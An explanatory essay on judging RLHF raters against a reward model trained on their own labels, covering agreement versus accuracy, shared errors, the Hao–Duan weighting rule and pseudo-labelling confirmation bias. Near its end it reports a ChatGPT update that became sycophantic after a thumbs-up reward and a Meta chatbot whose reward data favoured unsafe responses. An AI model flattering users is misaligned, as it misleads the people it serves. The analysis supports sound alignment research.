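# Judging raters by a reward model trained on their own labels

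## How raters come to be judged by a model trained on their labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. These people are called raters, and each judgement is a preference label. Some raters are more careful or better informed than others, and developers would like to give the better raters' labels more weight. Good raters are easy to identify when the right answers are known. When they aren't, which is often the case, developers commonly check each rater against a model trained on those same raters' labels. A mistake the model learns early can then affect whose labels it learns from next.

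### From preference labels to a reward model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three usual stages of RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This last stage uses the scores in place of raters' judgments, so errors in the reward model pass into the finished system.

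The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's. The chance is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard fitting method, which chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

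Suppose four raters compare A and B, and three choose A. The best-fitting probability that A is preferred is 75%, which requires a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the scores of A and B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that even a small shift in the preference probability, from 0.50 to 0.53, widens the gap by about 0.12. A real reward model is a neural network that must fit many pairs at once, often with a single label each. It cannot treat every pair separately, so it learns which features preferred responses tend to have.

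### Why developers want to weight raters

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why raters vary: limited knowledge of the subject, lack of time or effort, and "spamming", where a paid worker clicks through tasks to maximise income.

Even attentive raters may not know their own preferences well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses in each trial and then justify their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. Their choices also matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Some of that mismatch may reflect differences in taste, and missing a swap does not show that the first choice was wrong.

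Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of suspect labels in each of five public datasets. The estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. They used Cleanlab, software that flags labels at odds with a trained model's predictions, so the estimates measure disagreement with a model, and the highest is hard to interpret as a rate of plain mistakes.

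The usual way to find good raters is to mix in questions with known answers, called gold questions. These supply trusted labels, which come from outside the training process. But Shejole and colleagues point out that gold questions cost money and take up rater time, and that in many settings none exist. According to *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), most fine-tuning weights raters equally. Hao and Duan propose weighting raters by their squared error against the preferences customers later reveal.

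It is easy to reduce a dissenting rater's weight, but hard to know whether the rater deserves it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score, based on how consistent the rater is over time and across different framings of a question. In the four-rater example, halving the lone dissenter's weight raises the fitted probability for A from 75% to 86% and the gap from 1.1 to 1.8.

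### The loop

Without trusted labels, many methods take the reliability score from the reward model. Written out as separate steps, the procedure runs like this:

1. Developers fit the reward model to all the labels, typically with equal weights.
2. They compare each rater's labels with the model's predictions, that is, with the response to which the model gives the higher score. The share of matches is the rater's agreement score.
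3. They turn the agreement scores into rater weights, so that raters who match the model more often have more influence.
4. They refit the model with the new weights and go back to step 2.

In practice, the steps of this self-referential scoring are often combined into one statistical estimation. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the raters' reliability and the hidden "true" preference together, each from the current guess at the other, and then uses the result to adjust training. It explicitly assumes that a true preference exists for every comparison. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) summarises a standard model of rater quality in which each rater's parameter is the probability of reporting the "model-consistent label", so the parameter measures agreement with the model rather than accuracy.

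The approach works in some tests. Shejole and colleagues multiply the Bradley–Terry gap by a competency for each rater, which is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who answers at random, and −1 for one who systematically reverses the answer. They estimate competencies and scores together, with no gold questions. On about 250,000 judgements of which of two photographed people is older, where the true ages are known, their method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. On a much smaller set about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%. These gains are modest, although the organisers of the photograph dataset had already removed raters who failed gold questions. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters, plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated badly and the competency method held up much better.

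### Agreement is not accuracy

A short calculation shows how far an agreement score can stand in for accuracy. Suppose each item has two possible labels, one of them correct. Let a be the rater's accuracy, the share of items the rater labels correctly, and let q be the model's accuracy on the same items. The rater and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong, because each item has only one wrong label.

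If their errors are independent, both are right on a share aq of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − q). If their errors are not independent, let c be the covariance between the rater being correct and the model being correct. This is the amount by which the share "both right" exceeds aq. The share "both wrong" must exceed (1 − a)(1 − q) by the same amount, since a and q have not changed. Adding the two gives

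agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) + 2c

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation in terms of error rates. Here it is for a model that is right 80% of the time:

| Rater | a | c | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, independent errors | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Weaker, independent errors | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
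| Weaker, shared errors | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

When errors are independent, agreement with the model ranks the raters correctly, although a difference of 0.20 in accuracy shrinks to 0.12 in agreement. In the last row, the weaker rater still gets 30 items in 100 wrong, but 14 of those mistakes are on the 20 items the model gets wrong, compared with 6 if the errors were independent. This raises the weaker rater's agreement to 0.78, above the stronger rater's.

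When c = 0, the formula rearranges to (1 − q) + a(2q − 1), a straight line in a. If q is above one half, the line slopes upward, so better raters get higher scores. If q is exactly one half, every rater scores 0.5. If q is below one half, the line slopes downward and the worst raters get the highest scores.

Shared errors, which a rater and the model tend to make on the same items, can put raters in the wrong order even when the model is good. A weaker rater overtakes a stronger one when the weaker rater's covariance with the model exceeds the stronger rater's by more than half the accuracy gap times (2q − 1), which is 0.06 in the example. A more accurate model makes fewer errors for raters to share, so shared errors can affect the ranking less. Once q reaches 0.9, they cannot put the 0.7 rater ahead of the 0.9 rater, though raters closer in accuracy can still change places at any q below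 1.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a version of the relation that shows when a rater's score is too high. Accuracy minus agreement equals the model's error rate minus twice the rate at which rater and model are both wrong. A rater therefore scores above their true accuracy exactly when they share more than half of the model's errors. In the paper's example, a classifier takes the rater's place, and it and the model each get two of four items wrong, with one error in common. Agreement and accuracy are then both one half, even though the model does no better than chance.

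Scores are also capped for raters who are better than the model. A perfect rater scores only 0.8 against the model in the table, while a rater who gave all the same answers as that model would score 1.0 with an accuracy of 0.8.

Agreement can still be useful. Platanios and colleagues prove that if three or more classifiers err independently and beat chance, each one's accuracy can be calculated exactly from the agreement rates alone. But errors were not independent when they tried the method on classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "food". Joint errors were several times as common as independence would allow, even though the designers had worked to keep the classifiers independent. Estimates that assumed independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A method that allowed for dependence and used one more classifier reduced that to 0.5 points.

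The assumption that classifiers are better than chance is harder to do without. If every error rate e becomes 1 − e, the agreement rates between pairs do not change, so a crowd that is mostly right produces the same agreement data as its mirror image that is mostly wrong. The competency model of Shejole and colleagues has the same symmetry, since flipping the sign of every reward and every competency leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. Something has to rule out the mirror image, usually the assumption that raters who label correctly outnumber those who are systematically wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which weights each comparison instead of each rater, likewise depends on most comparisons being reliable.

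### Where shared errors come from

Training on a rater's labels is itself one reason a reward model shares the rater's errors. Pan and colleagues show that if a label has probability ρ of being wrong, the expected training loss on that item is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true preference plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one, so minimising the total means partly fitting the mistake. The AI developer Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorise so heavily that their performance collapses on a second pass over the same data.

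If every pair has one label and the model memorises them all, every rater scores 1 and the agreement score is meaningless. On the items of a rater with a = 0.7, such a model also has q = 0.7, and c is 0.21, so the formula gives 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.42 = 1. Real models don't memorise every label, but partial memorisation also raises agreement scores, and the effect should be stronger for raters who supplied more of the data.

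An obvious remedy is a held-out prediction, which comes from a model that did not train on the labels for that item. This prevents the model from repeating memorised labels, but it can still learn a rater's habits from their labels on other items. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained language models on three datasets while holding out all the examples from certain annotators. On one set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower for the unseen annotators than on a random split. In two of the datasets, adding a small share of a prolific annotator's examples to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that annotator's examples by 10 to 20 points. These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, which gave the models more of their style to learn, so the effect may well be smaller for bare preference labels.

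Shared errors also arise between parties that never trained on each other's labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third for random guessing. The researchers then used one model as the judge, grading the others against its answers instead of the answer key. The results showed both the ceiling and the shared-error effect. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the judge's company, and models more accurate than the judge scored too low.

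Adding more judges helps less than one would expect from their number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judge models are worth only about 3.5 independent ones because their errors overlap, even when all ten agree. There is less evidence about human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that people who work under the same stressful conditions may shift their preferences in the same direction, and that neither averaging nor quality checks based on agreement would remove such a shift. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and nobody has yet measured the size of the shift in preference data.

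### Three questions for any such system

Systems that score raters this way differ in three respects, each of which affects a term in the formula or the assumptions behind it.

- What does the system compare the rater with? It may be a model that trained on the very label under test, a held-out prediction, or a pooled verdict such as the published result by which the social network X filters raters of its Community Notes. The choice affects c.
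- What starts the process? With equal weights, the first model reflects whatever most raters favour, and q begins above one half only if the majority is reliable on the items at hand. Starting points matter even for methods that refine their estimates over many rounds. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, looked for a good initial estimate precisely because the later rounds can settle on a poor solution.
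- Does anything from outside enter? Crowd-BT, an earlier method that Shejole and colleagues describe, uses gold questions to set its first estimates of rater quality. Trusted labels can rule out the mirror-image solution, which no amount of further agreement data can do.

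## Weighting raters by accuracy: the Hao–Duan rule with and without an outside outcome

Hao and Duan proposed their squared-error rule in December 2024 and presented it at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2025. Its outcomes come from customers, outside the loop, so it is a useful example of what an outside outcome contributes. If the model's own prediction replaces that outcome, the formula stays the same and much of the mathematics still holds, but the rule no longer measures raters against the truth.

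### One round of the rule

Fine-tuning proceeds in rounds, for example one a week, and each round has three stages:

1. The current language model produces pairs of responses to a batch of prompts. For each pair, every rater reports a number r between 0 and 1, the probability that response A is the better one.
2. Developers take the weighted average of the reports, with every weight equal to 1 in the first round, and fine-tune the language model on these averages. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.
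3. Developers deploy the new model and learn from customers' experience which response was better. The outcome p is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. Developers then update each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (r − p)² over the batch)

The step size α sets how much an error reduces a rater's weight. Suppose α is 0.5, the batch has one pair, and customers prefer A. A rater who reported 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and keeps 98% of their weight, while a rater who reported 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49 and keeps 75.5%. Weights never grow, but stage 2 divides them by their total, so only their relative sizes matter.

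### Why honest reports pay

Hao and Duan assume that raters want influence and will misreport to get it. Each rater aims for the largest total weight over all rounds. Suppose a rater believes that A will win with probability b and reports r. The expected squared error is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (r − b)² is smallest when r = b, so the rater does best by reporting honestly. Lying now cannot help the rater later either, because each weight is a multiple of the previous one, so weight lost in this round lowers every later weight.

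Other reasonable-looking rules fail this test. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), an extended version of the same work, gives an example with thresholds: a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and 0 for anything further off. A rater who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6, and reports 0.6, has an expected weight of 0.3. Reporting 0.8 or more doubles it to 0.6.

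*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) had already analysed the squared-error update. It proves that a multiplicative update makes honesty optimal exactly when its factor is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest for an honest report. Absolute error, |r − p|, does not qualify, because raters then do best by rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1. For example, a rater who believes 0.49 reports 0 and a rater who believes 1 reports 1. The reports tie, although the two beliefs together clearly favour outcome 1. With squared error, even colluding raters cannot raise their combined expected weight by misreporting. That result relies on outcomes that the raters cannot affect.

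Even with true outcomes, a rater who wants influence has a reason to misreport, because Stage 2 uses each rater's share of the total weight and not the raw weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that honesty is not optimal for a rater who wants to maximize that share. For example, suppose five raters have equal weights and α = 0.5. Four of them report 0, and the fifth thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the outcome is 1, the other four lose half their weight, so any weight the fifth rater keeps is a larger share of the total. The fifth rater's best report is therefore about 0.58 instead of 0.5. The paper repairs the rule by basing each rater's change in weight on the difference between their own error and the weighted average error. This restores honesty for raters who look one round ahead, and the guarantee on total error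 is of the same order.

### What the regret bound compares

That guarantee concerns regret, which here means the total squared error of the weighted average minus the total squared error of the best single rater, chosen in hindsight. With equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With N raters and α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), Hao and Duan prove that their rule keeps it below

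3√(T ln N / 2)

Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Regret compares the weighted average with the best rater available, so if every rater is poor, the average may be poor too.

The bound also takes many rounds to become useful. For five raters and 100 rounds, it allows a regret of 0.27 per round, while a rater who always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25. The bound falls to 0.05 after about 2,900 rounds, or 55 years of weekly updates. The bound describes the worst case, and the rule can learn much faster when some raters are clearly better than others.

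Hao and Duan's first test was a simulation built around summaries of Reddit posts. They generated the raters' preferences at random between 0 and 1, and also generated the "true" preferences at random. With five raters, 100 rounds and 50 pairs a round, the weights came to follow the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, regret per round fell towards zero under the rule, but did not fall under equal weighting or when the system used the median report. Since no person judged any summaries, the simulation checks the arithmetic of the rule but not whether real customers' experience would identify the careful raters.

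The 2026 version adds a test with physical outcomes. The raters are radio users who report whether a channel is busy or idle, using sensing equipment of varying quality. Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on the combined reports over 20 rounds, and their rule had the highest win rate of the methods they compared. The win rate counts test items that the tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. It ignores items that only the original gets right, so it overstates the net gain for every method.

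### Replacing the outcome with the model's prediction

Suppose that no outside outcome is available and developers use the model's own prediction instead, so that p is 1 whenever a model trained on the weighted labels favours A. The derivation of honest reporting did not require p to be true, so it still holds if we replace b with m, the rater's probability that the model will favour A. The best report is then r = m, and the rater's opinion about which response is better matters only as evidence of what the model will predict.

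Suppose a rater is 90% sure that A is better but has learned from earlier rounds that the model has only a 30% chance of favouring it. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for a report of 0.3. With α = 0.5, the rater expects to keep 71.5% of their weight by reporting honestly and 89.5% by reporting 0.3.

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisors' opinions when firms evaluate them subjectively. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises it, a boss and an employee each have a noisy estimate of some number, and nobody will ever learn more about it. The boss wants the employee to work hard on the estimate, but can only reward closeness to the boss's own. Prendergast finds that firms may do better to give up such incentive pay altogether to keep workers honest. Similarly,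 a reward model used to score its own raters can only reward closeness to its own estimate. X's Community Notes provides some evidence on whether real raters respond as the workers in Prendergast's model do.

When the reward model is trained on the raters' reports, raters can also influence what they are forecasting. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasters have no such influence, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If every rater reports 1, the model learns to predict 1 and nobody has any error, and the same happens if every rater reports 0. Both situations are stable, and neither depends on which response is better. Hao and Duan (2024) prove a similar result for raters who gain weight only when the system picks their report as the median. These raters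 can all settle on any common number, whatever they privately prefer.

A better scoring formula would not solve this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies experts whose predictions affect the outcome. A prediction is a fixed point if it still matches the expert's beliefs after it is made public. When there are two possible outcomes and the expert's influence is limited, scoring rules can be designed so that the expert's best report is as close to a fixed point as desired, but the paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Here, even an exact fixed point would only be a correct forecast of the model.

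The protection against collusion disappears too. Three of five equally weighted raters can agree on an answer, making it the majority verdict, and then get perfect scores when they are judged by that verdict.

Some established methods work without outcomes and have the same weakness. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper examines expectation–maximization (EM), a standard way to estimate the right answers and the raters' reliability together. Suppose EM starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, and four of them have answered A. The paper's formula gives the fifth rater a 98.6% chance of being right if they also answer A, and a 7.3% chance if they answer B. The fifth rater therefore gains by siding with the majority, whatever they believe. Hao and Duan also construct a case in which one rater is always right and the others are always wrong, and show that EM can permanently settle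 on the majority's answers.

The regret bound still holds after the replacement, because its proof requires only that squared errors lie between 0 and 1. It now guarantees that the weighted average will match the model's predictions almost as well as the rater whose reports match them best, but even an average that matches them perfectly can be wrong.

### Five raters, two ways of scoring

A small example shows how much the two kinds of regret can differ. Five raters start with equal weights. All five are right on 80% of the items. On the other 20%, three make the same error and two are right. Each rater honestly reports a 0 or a 1. Let α be 0.5, which is larger than Hao and Duan's formula would give for a long run but makes the drift easy to see.

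If the raters are scored against the weighted majority, which stands in for the model, the three who share an error keep all their weight, because the majority verdict on the disputed items is their error and they match the verdict everywhere else. The two correct raters miss the verdict on 20% of the items, so each update multiplies their weights by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the raters are instead scored against true outcomes, the two correct raters keep all their weight, and each update multiplies the weights of the other three by 0.9. After four updates those three have a combined weight of 3 × 0.9⁴ = 1.97, just below the correct pair's 2, and the weighted majority becomes correct.

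| Updates | Correct pair's share, scored against majority | Error against majority | Error against truth | Correct pair's share, scored against truth | Error against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.032 | 0.072 | 40% | 0.072 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.019 | 0.097 | 50.4% | 0.049 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.007 | 0.132 | 66% | 0.024 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.001 | 0.171 | 85% | 0.005 |

The errors in the table are the mean squared errors of the weighted average. Under self-referential scoring, the error against the majority falls towards zero while the error against the truth rises towards 0.2, so a developer who watched only the first would think the system was improving. The correct raters make no mistakes, so regret measured against the truth grows by nearly 0.2 every round. Self-referential scoring does worse here than no scoring, since equal weights would have held the error against the truth at 0.072.

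Comparing raters with the weighted average instead of the majority verdict slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. The average starts at 40% support for the right answer, and the correct pair's share of the weight falls only from 40% to 34% in ten rounds. If three raters had been right and two wrong, self-referential scoring would have shifted weight toward the correct raters.

The damage is reversible as long as the correct raters keep dissenting. If true outcomes start to arrive after ten rounds of self-referential scoring, the majority becomes correct after 14 more updates instead of four, so each self-referential round adds one update to the recovery. Hao and Duan (2026) prove that, with outside outcomes, the time a better newcomer needs to overtake an established rater grows only with the logarithm of the established rater's lead. But the two correct raters could protect their weight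 by predicting the model's judgments and reporting the shared error themselves. Their knowledge would then be missing from the data, so later reweighting could not recover it.

The result in this example depends mostly on which items the model gets wrong. Hao and Duan allow for imperfect outcomes. If each recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most ε, the best report moves by at most ε and regret per round rises by at most 2ε. They assume that these errors are independent of the raters' reports. Suppose the recorded outcomes are wrong on a random 20% of items. The correct raters then disagree with them 20% of the time and the other three raters 32% of the time, so the correct raters still gain weight, and the weighted majority becomes correct after about six updates. If the weighted majority is used as the outcome instead, it is also wrong on 20% of items, but these are exactly the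 items the three raters get wrong, so those three rank above the correct raters.

One of Hao and Duan's own simulations would turn out the same way if developers used the raters' rounded average as the outcome. Their 2026 paper simulates five raters whose reports are, on average, about 0.05, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 from the truth. With true outcomes, the first rater ends up with over 90% of the weight. But the equal-weight average of the five is about 0.53 from the truth. Because that is more than one half, rounding the average would give the wrong outcome on nearly every item, and the weight would go to the fifth rater, the least accurate.

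Raters can still be scored against a stand-in for the truth. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with scoring against real outcomes when there were few questions. But the conditions are demanding. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), such scores reflect accuracy if the stand-in is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that, for honest reporting, respondents must think the combined estimate is better than their own belief, and everyone else must be truthful. The two correct raters in the example have good reason to doubt the combined estimate on the items where their labels are most useful.

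### How independent are customers' outcomes?

The original rule avoids these problems only if customers' experience does not depend on the raters' labels. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper assumes that developers learn the preferred response for every pair after deploying the new model. But that model has already learned from the raters' weighted labels, and customers see only its responses. A customer who receives one response can say whether it was satisfactory, but usually not whether an unseen alternative would have been better.

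In the five-rater example, suppose that the deployed model gives the wrong answer on the disputed items, as the majority's labels trained it to. Suppose also that customers notice each mistake with probability d and that developers count silence as approval. The recorded outcome is then correct on a fraction d of those items. The two correct raters have an average error of 0.2(1 − d) and the other three 0.2d, so the correct raters gain only if customers catch more than half of the mistakes. If customers catch 30%, the correct pair's share falls from 40% to about 30% in ten rounds, even though only 14% of all recorded outcomes are wrong. Customers may well notice 30% of bad restaurant tips, but they are less likely to notice a plausible error in a summary of a document they have not read.

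Customers' reactions may also measure something other than quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the optional "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot gave to responses. The data favoured unsafe responses. Filtering with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the developers relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If customers like flattery, a rule that weights raters by customers' reactions will give more weight to raters who also like it.

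In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan restrict the rule to questions with a checkable physical answer, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was busy. For roads in California, the answer can come from nearly 40,000 sensors in the pavement, whose readings reach outside companies after a delay. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Even the sensor readings are not fully independent of the model, since a popular navigation app that predicts congestion may send enough drivers elsewhere to prevent it. But the sensors record the traffic whether or not the raters or the model expected it, whereas customers cannot judge a response they never saw.

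## Confirmation bias when a model learns from its own predictions

Researchers were training models on their own predictions before RLHF existed, mainly to save on labelling images. In that setting the model produces the labels it learns from, without raters, so it is easier to see how a wrong prediction grows stronger. Later methods use the model to decide which of people's labels to trust, which is close to deciding which people to trust.

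### Pseudo-labelling

Suppose a developer has 500 photos with correct labels and tens of thousands with none. Pseudo-labelling puts the unlabelled photos to use:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled photos.
2. Run it on the unlabelled photos and record its predictions as if they were labels. These are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train the classifier on both sets together.
4. Replace the pseudo-labels with the classifier's latest predictions and go back to step 3.

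If most of the predictions are right, the classifier can learn from far more photos, but it also learns from the wrong predictions. Suppose it gives a photo of a dog a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog". If the pseudo-label is "cat", the training loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training can reduce it only by making "cat" more probable. Let g be the cat score minus the dog score, so that the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^−g), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each training step raises g in proportion to one minus that probability. With a step size of 1, the probability rises from 60% to 69%, 75% and 80% in three steps. The classifier has received no new evidence about the photo, and the probability would rise by the same amount if the photo did show a cat. Only what the classifier learns from other photos can reverse this increase.

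Developers can weaken this push by using the whole prediction as a "soft" pseudo-label, instead of only the top class as a "hard" one. A soft pseudo-label of 60% cat and 40% dog already matches the prediction, so fitting it changes nothing. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. A classifier trained on 10,000 true labels alone was right 63.9% of the time. Adding hard pseudo-labels lowered its accuracy to 59.2%, and adding soft ones lowered it to 62.2%. On two easier datasets both kinds helped, and soft labels helped slightly more. But a label that matches the prediction also teaches the classifier very little, so some methods add a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions. With two classes, that term pushes g further in whichever direction it already points.

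In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues define confirmation bias as overfitting to a network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. They measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes, keeping the true labels for either 500 or 4,000 of the 45,000 training photos. They used soft pseudo-labels with a confidence term and tested two remedies. The table shows the error rates on 5,000 other photos.

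| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels in each batch of 100 | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 true labels, plain pseudo-labelling got more than half the photos wrong. A network trained only on the 500 labelled photos had an error of 43.6%. The 44,500 pseudo-labels therefore seem to have done more harm than good, although the second network used somewhat different settings and a different test set. With 4,000 true labels, pseudo-labels clearly helped, as the error without them was higher, at 19.3%. Arazo and colleagues also tracked how much probability the network put on its wrong predictions. This probability rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling, and the remedies reduced it.

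Mixup blends random pairs of photos and blends their labels in the same proportions. If a photo labelled "cat" makes up 70% of the blend and a photo labelled "ship" makes up 30%, the network trains on the target "70% cat, 30% ship". Such targets push the network less towards certainty than single labels do.

The minimum share of true labels is needed because random batches contain too few of them. With 500 true labels among 45,000 photos, a random batch of 100 photos contains about one, and the other 99 train the network to repeat its earlier predictions. Raising the number to 16 gives the true labels a steady influence. With 64 per batch, however, the error went back up to 19.4%, presumably because the network saw the same 500 photos too often and the rest too seldom.

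How well these remedies work also depends on the network. When Arazo and colleagues applied both to another common design, a Wide ResNet, the error with 500 labels was 29.5%. The network was fitting wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true labels. They reduced the error to 10.9% by also randomly switching off parts of the network during training and altering the photos more.

### When true labels run short

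Confirmation bias can worsen abruptly as true labels become scarcer. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) used FlexMatch, then one of the best pseudo-labelling methods, to train a small network on "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 20, 10 or 5 true labels per crescent, but much less accurate with 2. FlexMatch also deteriorated abruptly on CIFAR-10 once labels became scarce enough.

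Wen and colleagues attribute this to early training. At the start the network relies mostly on the true labels, so when there are very few of them it makes many wrong predictions, and later training corrects these only slightly. In the two-moons runs, most of the correction was over after 25 of 200 iterations. To test the explanation, they gave the network better pseudo-labels, made by clustering the points, for five rounds of training. They did this at the start, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Over 20 runs, the earlier the network got these labels, the more accurate it was at the end.

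So a developer who can collect only a few trusted labels has reason to collect them early. In the five-rater example, true outcomes could undo the damage even when they came late, because the correct raters kept dissenting, but pseudo-labels come from the model itself, so there are no raters to dissent.

Another option is to use true labels to correct whatever produces the pseudo-labels. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, train two networks side by side, a teacher and a student:

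1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled photos, and the student takes one training step on those pseudo-labels.
2. The updated student classifies a batch of photos with true labels, which gives a loss.
3. The teacher's parameters move in the direction that would have made that loss smaller.

In ordinary pseudo-labelling, nothing penalises a confident wrong pseudo-label. Here, if a pseudo-label makes the student worse on photos with known answers, the teacher becomes less likely to produce it again. In principle the teacher should minimise the student's final loss, but computing that would mean tracing the student's whole training run for every change to the teacher, so the method considers only the effect on the student's next update.

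Pham and colleagues also tried two moons, with 2,000 points and six true labels. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling started from a bad classifier and misclassified half of the points, including some of the six with true labels. Meta Pseudo Labels separated the crescents correctly, and over repeated runs it did so much more often than ordinary pseudo-labelling. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, with 10% of the true labels, it reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for a strong existing method and 76.9% for ordinary training on all the labels. The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because the teacher also trained directly on the true labels and the student had a final round of training on them. The feedback can also correct only errors that make the student less accurate on the labelled photos. If the labelled set contains no huskies, a teacher that labels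 every husky a wolf may never be corrected.

### Choosing labels by their loss

In a related problem, every photo has a label from a person, but some of the labels are wrong and nobody knows which. One popular approach is to train only on labels with a small loss. The loss on a label is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to that label, so it is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. This approach therefore scores each label separately by how well it agrees with the model, and keeps the ones that agree.

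This works early in training because networks tend to learn clean, easy patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. Thousands of correctly labelled dogs have features in common, but if the wrong labels are random, each has to be memorised separately. So for a while, the labels the network fails to fit are disproportionately wrong. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this to schedule how many labels to drop. The network starts by training on everything. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share of labels it drops rises steadily to match the share that is wrong, and then stays there.

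A single network that selects its own training data reinforces its choices. Suppose it keeps a few wrong labels in the first batch because they happen to fit its predictions. Training on them lowers their loss and the loss of similar wrong labels, so the network is more likely to keep those in the next batch. Correct labels for the same photos now have a higher loss, so the network drops them.

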